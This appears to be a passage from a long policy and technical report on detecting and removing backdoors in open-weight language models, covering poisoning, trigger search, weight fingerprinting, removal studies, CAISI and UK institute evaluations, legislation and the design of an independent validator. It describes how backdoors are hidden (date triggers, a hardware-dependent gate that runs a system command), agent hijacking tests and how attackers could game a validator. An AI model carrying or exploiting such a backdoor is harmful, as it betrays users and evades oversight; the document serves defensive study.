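Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance. The pruning also affected only about 0.15% of the model's weights. Merging had a larger effect in *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026). Combining backdoored models with clean ones cut the attack success rate from 93–99% to 20–27%, but more than doubled the models' perplexity on simple stories.

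A test result is therefore more likely to hold for a copy if the tester found a backdoor than if the tester found none. A compressed copy probably keeps the original's backdoor. But even if the original tested clean, whoever made the copy could have added a backdoor, or the original could contain the kind mentioned earlier, which activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. If a company's serving software began adding the current date to the prompt template, the fruit-naming model would start producing fruit names on 1 January 2031, even though its file is the same one that passed the test. Access to tools also affects behaviour, as Alt's experiments with a simulated robot arm showed.

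### Hashes, signatures and component lists

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. If a tester publishes the hash and a user gets the same one from their own copy, the two files are almost certainly identical. A match doesn't show who made the file or whether it is safe.

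Large models usually come as several files, with the prompt template and tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) stored separately from the weights. A tester should publish a hash for each file, so that a user who checks the weights doesn't miss an altered template. A hash can also fail to match when the weights are the same, because saving them in another format changes the hash but not the answers the model calculates. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a commercial tool that identifies models by their content, so that a company can track versions across its own machines, cloud storage and Hugging Face.

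To add a digital signature, the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. It isn't evidence of what the model learned, because a developer who had planted a backdoor could still sign the file. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a paper by Verma and Patel from the security company Trend Micro, says that developers rarely sign models and that signatures don't always cover the weights.

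A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into a model. The AI version of SPDX, a standard format for such lists, has entries for the model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software. Verma and Patel propose adding hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning and the results of tests for triggers. Such a list helps a company find every model that used a suspect dataset. But the developer writes the list, and an attacker would leave out the poisoned data. Cisco warns that people can fake the documentation on model repositories and remove or change important details.

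### Ancestry and what it can show

A Cisco standard accepts three kinds of evidence that a model derives from a particular parent: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the weights, and an authoritative outside analysis. Similar names and architectures don't count, and if the evidence is ambiguous, the standard treats the models as unrelated.

In *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues tested whether a model's ancestry is still detectable after another company has fine-tuned and renamed it. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own models. NVIDIA had documented these origins, so the researchers could check their methods against known answers.

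They used two fingerprints. Cisco's tool compares the weights directly, using five measures. The other, from the company VAIL, runs each model on fixed text and converts its next-token scores into a list of numbers. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models:

| Origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of the 15 nearest (Cisco) | Qwen share of the 100 nearest (VAIL) |
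|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, which is good evidence that traces of ancestry survive. But the groups overlap too much for this count to identify any one model's parent. With Cisco's tool, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% among both the Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own.

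Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent is more informative. *modelDNA* (2026) cites earlier work in which one weight fingerprint correlated above 0.9 between parent and derivative, and roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models. Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another's outputs. *Stemma* (2026) instead looks for ancestry in a model's answers to 40 questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can get around methods for tracing a model's origin, but that these methods are often still informative.

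Chang and colleagues' list of models gives a small indication of how often labels hide a model's ancestry, though they don't estimate the rate. Only one of the 27 Qwen-based Nemotron models has "Qwen" in its name, whereas all nine Llama-based ones have "Llama". A buyer who relied on the names would have missed nearly all the Qwen connections, but one who read NVIDIA's documentation would have found them. A model's ancestry can also include several earlier models. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model that was itself a version of Qwen.

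The study found that derivatives resembled their parent models, but it did not test whether they inherited backdoors, biases or security flaws. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which specially built backdoors survived fine-tuning or passed from one model to another through distillation. CrowdStrike's results for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also suggest that problems can pass to a derivative. A known problem in a parent model is therefore a reason to test its derivatives for the same problem, but it does not prove that they have it. Attribution also does not certify that a model behaves benignly (*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

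### What public training data would add

Public training data would let a tester check a candidate trigger. If a scanner returned the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the tester could search the data for it and see what text followed. Without a candidate, the search is much harder, because 250 poisoned documents among many millions can look like ordinary web pages.

The tester also needs to know that the published data is what the developer used. Reproducible training would help to establish this. The developer would publish the code, the settings, the random numbers and the data in the order it was used, and somebody else would repeat the training and compare the weights. A perfect match would show that these materials produced this model, but it would not rule out poison in the published data, which would affect both copies.

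Repeating the whole training process would be very expensive for a large model. A tester could instead repeat random stretches of training between saved versions, but this could easily miss poison confined to one stretch. If the tester repeated 25 of 500 stretches, the chance of including the poisoned one would be 5%. Computers can also round numbers slightly differently, so the tester might have to accept small differences that could conceal a backdoor.

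Outsiders could not repeat the training of most open models, because few developers publish even the materials, as the Swiss consortium mentioned earlier does. They can sometimes recover part of a model's history from the weights alone. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes finding traces of models' initial values in their published weights and matching them to a type of chip. These traces are evidence of how training started, but they don't show which documents the model was trained on.

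### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Several 2026 studies tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second, "dummy" backdoor and then remove it, hoping that the hidden one will go too:

1. Train the model to produce the suspected kind of payload whenever a known trigger, "BadMagic", appears.
2. Train it to respond normally when "BadMagic" appears.

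This can work because different triggers for the same payload have similar effects inside a model. The researchers found that the changes in activations caused by two triggers mostly had a cosine similarity between 0.6 and 1 in the middle and later layers (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

BackFlush, the method of Rachapudi and colleagues, also teaches the model something and then removes it, but uses harmless science questions instead of a dummy backdoor. They compared it with Locphylax, an older method that plants and removes artificial triggers. The table shows results for models that already had a backdoor:

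| Method and study | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B, Mistral 7B | 55–93% | 0–7% | Quality score 10–13% lower for Mistral, little or no loss for the others |
| BackFlush, Rachapudi and colleagues | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B, Mistral 7B | 93–99% | About 1% | Perplexity 11–25% higher |
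| Locphylax, Rachapudi and colleagues | Same | 93–99% | 13–27% | Perplexity 57–85% higher |

These reductions are large, but the dummy backdoor barely helped when its payload was of a different kind from the hidden one, so the user has to guess what the attacker wanted. Rachapudi and colleagues report success without such a guess, which is hard to reconcile with that result and needs independent replication. They also give inconsistent sizes for two of their three models, about 1 billion parameters in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another.

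Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor from a model sometimes removes others. They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors, and removed one backdoor at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the model to German also removed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of others. A short period of further training on clean text removed none of the backdoors. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

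The researchers in all three studies could measure how much of the backdoor remained because they knew the triggers. As with safety training, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who had prepared for it, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could design backdoors to resist theirs.

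### Cleaning or discarding a flagged model

For most buyers, discarding a flagged model is safer than cleaning it. The defence ministry's model in the previous section had a 53% chance of having a backdoor after it was flagged. If cleaning removed nine out of ten such backdoors, an optimistic guess against an informed attacker, the chance would fall to about 5%. Switching to a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance would make the risk about 50 times lower than that, without relying on an unproven repair.

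Cleaning makes more sense when the model is hard to replace, for example because a company has spent months fine-tuning it or because few other models handle the language the company needs. The result is also easier to trust if somebody has found the trigger, since the company can then check whether the payload still appears. However, an attacker who planted one backdoor may have planted others. A cleaned model is a new file with a new hash, so earlier test results no longer cover it. This also applies to repaired models that companies publish, such as Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder.

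### When to test again

Suppose a bank has tested a coding model and recorded the hashes, prompt template, serving software and tools. If it copies the model to another server and all of these match, it doesn't need a new test. These events do call for one:

- **The weights change.** The bank installs a new release, a compressed copy or a merged model. It should repeat the full set of tests.
- **The bank fine-tunes the model.** It should repeat the full set and also compare the new weights with the version it tested, which can serve as the reference model.
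- **The template, standing instructions or serving software change.** The weights are the same, so the bank can skip the weight analysis and repeat the behavioural tests.
- **The model gets a new tool or wider access.** The bank should repeat the sandbox test with that tool before giving the model real data.
- **The model starts serving a new kind of customer.** The bank should run matched prompts that name those customers.
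- **Someone finds a backdoor in a parent model.** The bank should try the reported trigger on its own copy the same day.
- **A much better detector appears.** The bank should run it even if nothing about the model has changed.

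## Who tests open models now

Few companies could run all of these tests themselves, so most depend on what others have published about a model. Many organisations test open models, but most check for hacking ability, weak safeguards or malware. Those that look for hidden behaviour in released models are usually companies selling a product or service.

| Group | Published work on hidden behaviour | What it can do about a finding | What it gains from a finding |
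|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Experiments with backdoors they planted themselves | Delay, retrain or withdraw a model | A chance to fix the problem before customers notice |
| Hosting sites | Malware scans, which don't cover the weights' behaviour | Label or remove a model | Users' trust, but fewer models to offer |
| Cloud companies | A scanner for planted triggers | Stop offering a model | Customers' trust, but less to sell |
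| Security firms | Matched-prompt tests and replays of incidents | Publish it and warn clients | Publicity and customers |
| Rival developers | One record of an unrequested upload | Publish it | A competitor's customers |
| Government institutes | Studies of poisoning and sandbagging in test models | Advise ministers and agencies | Support for their government's policy |
| Nonprofits and academics | Detection methods and collections of test models | Publish it | Reputation and grants |

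### Companies and researchers

Developers are best placed to find a backdoor that an outsider planted, because they have the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. They can also delay a release while they test. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai's stated concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not backdoor triggers. A developer's own tests are also worth very little if the developer is suspected of planting the backdoor.

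Some developers now let outside evaluators examine their models. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. These arrangements do not give the evaluators access to the training data of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which make many of the open models that companies download.

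Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware but doesn't check the weights for backdoors. It can remove a model from its site, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Cloud companies can refuse to offer a model, and Microsoft has a tool that could inform that decision. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the trigger scanner described earlier as a practical way to check large numbers of open-weight models. The results published so far come from a research test, not a public screening of the models that Microsoft sells access to. Microsoft also has mixed incentives. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, mentions reports that Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek on American servers as a cheaper alternative to its other AI products, and a clean scan would help sell that service.

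Most of the public evidence about hidden behaviour in real releases comes from security firms and one rival developer: the matched-prompt tests by CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo, Cohere's upload trace, and Check Point's replays of it. These companies can publish what they find, but they can't make a developer answer questions or hand over data. Alarming results attract far more attention than clean ones, so a company that tests ten models and finds nothing has little reason to publish that. The published findings therefore probably make problems look more common than they are.

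Academics and nonprofits have less to gain from accusing a particular developer. They have built most of the methods and test sets, including ToxScreen and AuditBench. But their experiments mostly use backdoors they planted themselves, because they can't score a method without knowing the right answer. A new detector also makes a better paper than a routine scan of the latest Qwen release, though the scan would be more useful to a buyer.

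### What CAISI has tested

The US government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it under the new name. NIST now also calls it CAISSI. The Commerce Department said the centre's new role included assessing foreign rivals' AI systems for possible backdoors and other covert behaviour.

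CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank. CAISI has since published a sixth, on GLM-5.3.

| Model | Date of evaluation | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Behind American models |
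| Kimi K2 Thinking | After its release in November 2025 | Hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics | Best Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General ability | About eight months behind the best models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking and jailbreaks | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | July 2026 | Hacking and safeguards against it | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
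| GLM-5.3 | After its release in August 2026 | Included hacking ability | Best open-weight model at hacking so far |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first and broadest of these. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. One part tested agent hijacking. The tester hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and counts how often the agent obeys it instead of the user. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. This kind of test can miss a backdoor, because a model with a secret trigger could resist every hijacking attempt in the test and still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

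Another part of the evaluation came closer to a test for hidden behaviour. Digital Watch reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI was looking for a widely expected bias, on subjects where it was easy to predict. CAISI could extend the approach to matched-prompt tests of code.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation also covered safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that the model would help an agent develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The model appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI finished its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 22 days after the model's release.

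The Kimi K3 test was quicker and narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and a few days before the planned release of its weights. On a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers noted that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

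None of the main findings from these six evaluations concerns a trigger. The evaluations test how capable a model is, how easily someone can misuse it and, in DeepSeek's case, whether it repeats propaganda. CAISI may have searched for backdoors without publishing the results, especially if the work is classified. But a buyer can't treat a CAISI evaluation as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

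CAISI can't ban a model or make a Chinese developer hand over training data. Its findings may matter more when the government is the buyer. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate models during federal procurement for USAi, a government AI service. That evaluation could include a search for backdoor triggers for a fairly small number of models, and the government could reject any model that failed.

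### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has published more on hidden behaviour than CAISI has, but mainly on models that researchers altered to behave this way. It took part in the 250-document poisoning study and ran the sandbagging exercise described earlier.

UK AISI's published tests of popular open models are about hacking. The institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It gave them short tasks that each tested a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty, and longer attacks on simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. Like the joint test of Kimi K3, these tests measured what the models can do when someone asks them to attack.

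The institute therefore has the skills and access to the files, but it has not publicly used them to search a major release for backdoor triggers. There is a reasonable case for its priorities. A model that helps people break into banks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and testers can measure that ability in weeks. A search for backdoors could take much longer and rule out very little. The institute also has no legal power to stop a release.

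### The November 2026 House report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the Homeland Security Committee, one of the report's five findings is that the models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Tests of this kind have found differences worth following up, but none has shown that anyone planted them.

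The committees' other evidence is about Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which NIST and an American developer found could build complete software exploits by itself. Its refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes that cost an estimated $4,400. This risk is serious, but it doesn't involve hidden behaviour and isn't limited to Chinese models. CAISI points out that users who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards.

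The committees make a stronger case that buyers often don't know which model they are using. They investigated three companies:

- **Anysphere** makes Cursor, a popular coding tool. It built its own model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer recognised it.
- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
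- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

If somebody found a trigger in Moonshot's base model, Cursor's customers would need to test Composer 2 for it. They wouldn't have known to do so before the independent developer discovered that Composer 2 was built on that model. Airbnb's choice of American servers wouldn't protect it from a backdoor, because a model can give a bad answer from any server. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, according to the committees, using American servers does greatly reduce the risk of user data going straight to China.

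Three of the committees' 12 recommendations would help buyers know which models they are using: a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would depend on records of where models come from, because an American product with an American name, such as Composer 2, can be built on a Chinese model.

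The 2026 report presents the view of the two committee chairmen, both Republicans. It has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all of the chairmen's evidence. The select committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek had support from both parties. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released it jointly (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

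### What the law requires

No general US federal law requires developers to check open models for backdoors, or private companies to check them before use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked American developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before release. The testing covered the models' ability to exploit security flaws and did not apply to Chinese developers. FDD wrote in July that the arrangement appeared to have collapsed. A voluntary framework dated 31 July exists, but the government has refused to release it under freedom of information law, according to Bot Mutiny.

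Congress has mostly considered where models come from, rather than how to test them. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes a proposed ban with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Another bill, which advanced in September 2026, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising these risks could lead to more testing, but only of Chinese models.

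The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, even if the model is open. Free and open models are exempt from much of the technical documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require these tests to include a search for triggers. The data summary covers only broad sources, so 250 poisoned pages wouldn't show up in it.

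These duties rarely apply to people who make derivative models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

Some companies that build on open models will have a duty close to backdoor testing. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have appropriate measures to prevent and detect poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. It doesn't define which measures are sufficient, which would be hard to do given how detectors perform. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

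The Commission has more formal power than CAISI or the UK institute. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, request its recall and fine a developer that refuses. But a recall, like a Hugging Face takedown, would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether openness makes a model safer

The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, argues that open weights let anyone inspect a model and fix it. This is the traditional case for open-source software, and some good examples support it. In 2024, an engineer noticed that logins on a Linux machine had become about half a second slower, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Other people could then work out what the malicious code did and remove it.

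*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, argues that an expert can take an ordinary program apart, even without its source code, and eventually describe everything it does, but that nobody can do this with a model's weights. Semgrep also recalls a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. Thompson's compiler added a backdoor to programs, including new versions of the compiler itself, so reading the source code would not have revealed it. A model might similarly inherit a behaviour from an earlier model it was built from, which no one thinks to examine.

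Semgrep concludes that AI needs independent auditors, and that developers should let them check the data, the filtering and the stages of training. It also says companies should worry about any model whose history they can't understand, whichever country it comes from.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, agrees about auditors but not about the reasoning. Reverse engineering is for cases where somebody has withheld the source code, it argues, while the problem with models is whether anyone has tampered with them. The blog's remedies are a verified history, training that others can repeat, and files that show signs of tampering. These would help a great deal against someone who alters a model after its release, but much less against a developer that planted the backdoor itself.

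The experiments described earlier support part of each argument. Without the weights, Khilar could not have recovered triggers by subtracting one model from another, and outsiders could not repeat Hirundo's test on the same version of Qwen3-Coder. Buyers of closed models have far less ability to run or repeat such tests. But weights are harder to interpret than source code. Other people could read the code the XZ engineer found and see what it did, whereas someone who finds a suspicious pattern in a model's weights still has to guess what it does, and can't confirm a repair without the trigger. Open weights make independent testing possible, but someone still has to do it, and the methods are not yet good enough to show that a model has no backdoor.

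### National rivalry and industry influence

Critics have some reason to suspect that government testing follows foreign policy. NIST says CAISI's tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's news page lists separate evaluations of Chinese open-weight models but not of any American ones, although CAISI has used American models for comparison.

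Testers also have legitimate reasons to start with Chinese models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that Chinese developers are subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which can require them to assist the state. These developers also make many of the most capable and popular open models, so a tester with limited time would probably choose several of them even with no interest in the rivalry with China.

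CAISI appears to report its results honestly. It called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model of its time and reported that it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models. It published the Kimi K3 results with a British partner, and other groups can run the main benchmark themselves. Political pressure is more likely to affect which models CAISI tests and what it looks for. People can also use almost any result to support the same policy, by arguing that American companies should avoid weak Chinese models or that strong ones are a threat. CNAS cites CAISI's reports in arguing that the United States should "go on offense" against China's AI developers.

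The evidence of industry influence is clearer for Congress than for CAISI. Gizmodo noted that the 2025 House report on DeepSeek drew on testimony from OpenAI, a direct competitor, which accused DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs. For the 2026 report, the committees consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and one of the developers supplied evidence about Zhipu's hacking ability. Those companies know the subject well, but they would gain customers from a ban on Chinese models. The committees also criticised American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, so they did not simply adopt the industry's views.

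Nonprofits can face another kind of pressure, because a developer that gives them access can also limit what they publish. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has said Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for one of its assessments. Someone who tests a downloaded model doesn't need the developer's permission, so in this respect it's easier to be independent when testing open models than closed ones.

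CAISI could answer much of the criticism by running the same tests on American open models, such as gpt-oss, and publishing every result, including those that show no problems. The American models would also serve as controls, like those in the matched-prompt tests, and make any gap in results easier to interpret.

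## How an independent validator could be built

None of the organisations that test open models regularly and publicly searches the most popular ones for backdoors. A new validator could do this without anyone's permission, because it can download the weights, examine them for as long as it likes and publish what it finds. But without a cooperating client, it would have nobody to provide the training data or explain an odd result, and an original model often has no clean reference model to compare it with.

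Most guidance for outside testers assumes that the developer controls access to the model. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, expressly excludes open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

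### From choosing a model to retesting it

A validator could divide the work so that the people who run the tests don't decide what to announce:

| Step | Main work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose models | Rank releases and popular derivatives by use and possible damage | A selection panel without developers or funders |
| Fix the file | Record hashes, prompt template, software, settings and hardware | The lead tester |
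| Test | Run behavioural tests, trigger searches and white-box analysis from a written plan | The lead tester, who may add tests but not drop any |
| Reproduce | Repeat each finding from the file and written instructions | A second team at another institution |
| Ask the developer | Send the evidence and invite corrections | A verdict panel, which sets the deadline |
| Publish | Release the result, including clean results | The verdict panel |
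| Retest | Repeat the tests that a change affects | The lead tester, from a published list of events |

The panel could start by testing the 200 models that account for nearly half of all downloads. It should also consider where models are used, since a backdoor in an agent at a power company could do more harm than one in a chatbot with ten times as many users. It should pick some models at random so that attackers can't count on a minor derivative going untested. It should also include American and European models, both for fairness and as controls.

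Matching hashes show that two copies of a model have the same weights, but the same weights can behave differently on different chips. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that was harmless on an NVIDIA chip but ran a system command on an Apple one. CertiK trained the model to request a tool, then trained a gate inside it to suppress the request. The gate failed on the Apple chip because chips round numbers slightly differently. A validator that tested only on rented NVIDIA machines would have missed this backdoor. A validator should therefore repeat at least the behavioural tests on each common type of hardware and name the hardware in its verdict.

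The methods are more useful together than separately. For example, if analysis of the weights suggests that the word "invoice" is a trigger, the testers can give the model invoices in a sandbox and see what it does. As with matched prompts, they should confirm any suspicious result on fresh samples.

The second team should also work blind. The first team could give it ten conditions without saying which one is the suspected trigger. If the payload appears only under that condition, the second team has confirmed the finding. It should also rerun some of the tests that found no backdoor, since a careless first team would report many such results.

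**Asking the developer.** The validator should show its finding to the developer, who may have an innocent explanation and is the only one able to search the training data for the trigger. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not veto the result. Asking would also alert a developer that planted the backdoor, so the validator should warn the model's largest users at the same time. Publishing the trigger would let anyone use it against copies still in service, but without it, people who run derivatives can't check them. A short private warning period followed by full publication seems the best compromise. Waiting for a fix makes less sense than it does with ordinary software, because the developer can't recall the copies.

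**Retesting.** Each result should expire on a set date, or sooner if something happens that calls for a new test, such as the events listed for the bank's coding model.

### Proving that the validator can find backdoors

Buyers can't judge a validator by its record on real models, because nobody knows which of those have backdoors. The validator therefore needs regular blind trials. These could follow the standard check for detectors, with an outside group preparing backdoored and clean models for the validator to tell apart. The group should publish a hash of the answer key before each trial so that anyone can later check that the answers weren't changed.

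The clean models should include awkward cases, such as models trained with unusual learning rates, strong political training or openly removed safeguards. Some of the backdoors should come from people who have studied the validator's published methods and tried to evade them. The testers shouldn't know the payloads or how many models have a backdoor.

Suppose a trial contains 300 clean models and 100 backdoored ones, ten of each of ten kinds. If the validator flags 60 of the backdoored models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. If it flags three clean models, its false positive rate is probably between 0.2% and 3%. The results for each kind of backdoor are more informative but much less precise. If the validator flags all ten models of one kind, its true sensitivity to that kind could still be as low as 74%, and if it flags none, as high as 26%. The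 validator should publish all of these figures, including the kinds it missed completely, because an overall sensitivity of 60% would mislead a buyer worried about a kind it never finds.

The validator's staff may also work harder during a trial than on an ordinary day. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that developers test training-data filters by planting samples they know to be malicious. If these get through, somebody may have compromised the filter. An outside group could test the validator in the same way, by slipping planted models into its normal queue disguised as new derivatives.

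Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to run exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading AI models. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on American networks using only publicly available tools. Its success helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. These exercises would provide much more realistic test models than researchers can build alone, because the attackers would have to get their poison past a real developer's defences.

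### What to publish and what to keep secret

An attacker who knows all the tests can train a model to pass them. So the validator could publish its process, general methods, trial results and the evidence for each finding, but keep secret the exact customer names, dates, tasks and thresholds it will use next. It can release test sets when it retires them. Blind trials make this secrecy more acceptable because they let buyers see how well the tests work without revealing their contents.

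Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue for hiding how data filters work, and suggest splitting the knowledge between teams so that no insider can reveal all of it. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. At a validator, an oversight board should be able to inspect everything.

A project raising money on Manifund, a site for funding charitable work, plans to build a safety index that tests open models on both public and private questions. It will publish the gap between each model's two scores. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them. The index would measure traits such as resistance to jailbreaks, so it wouldn't detect backdoors, but a validator could use the same comparison.

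Keeping the tests secret doesn't help if attackers can use the validator to check whether their backdoors are caught. Suppose the tests catch 90% of backdoors of a given kind, and an attacker submits 20 versions of a backdoored model under different names. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The attacker would then release a version that passed. The validator should therefore choose most models itself, test only models that are already public, and look for near-copies of models it has flagged.

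### The Huawei centre

The closest precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. It examined Huawei's equipment for use in British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, owned and funded the centre, but the staff were British nationals with security clearance.

In *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 report to the UK Parliament, the Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. Only three of the five network operators with Huawei equipment used Huawei's evaluation centre. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted the centre's staff to work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, or at least to have stronger oversight.

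The government chose stronger oversight and set up a board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government and the network operators. The operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities together, and an NCSC technical director approved the year's programme. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, while the NCSC separately judged the quality of its technical work.

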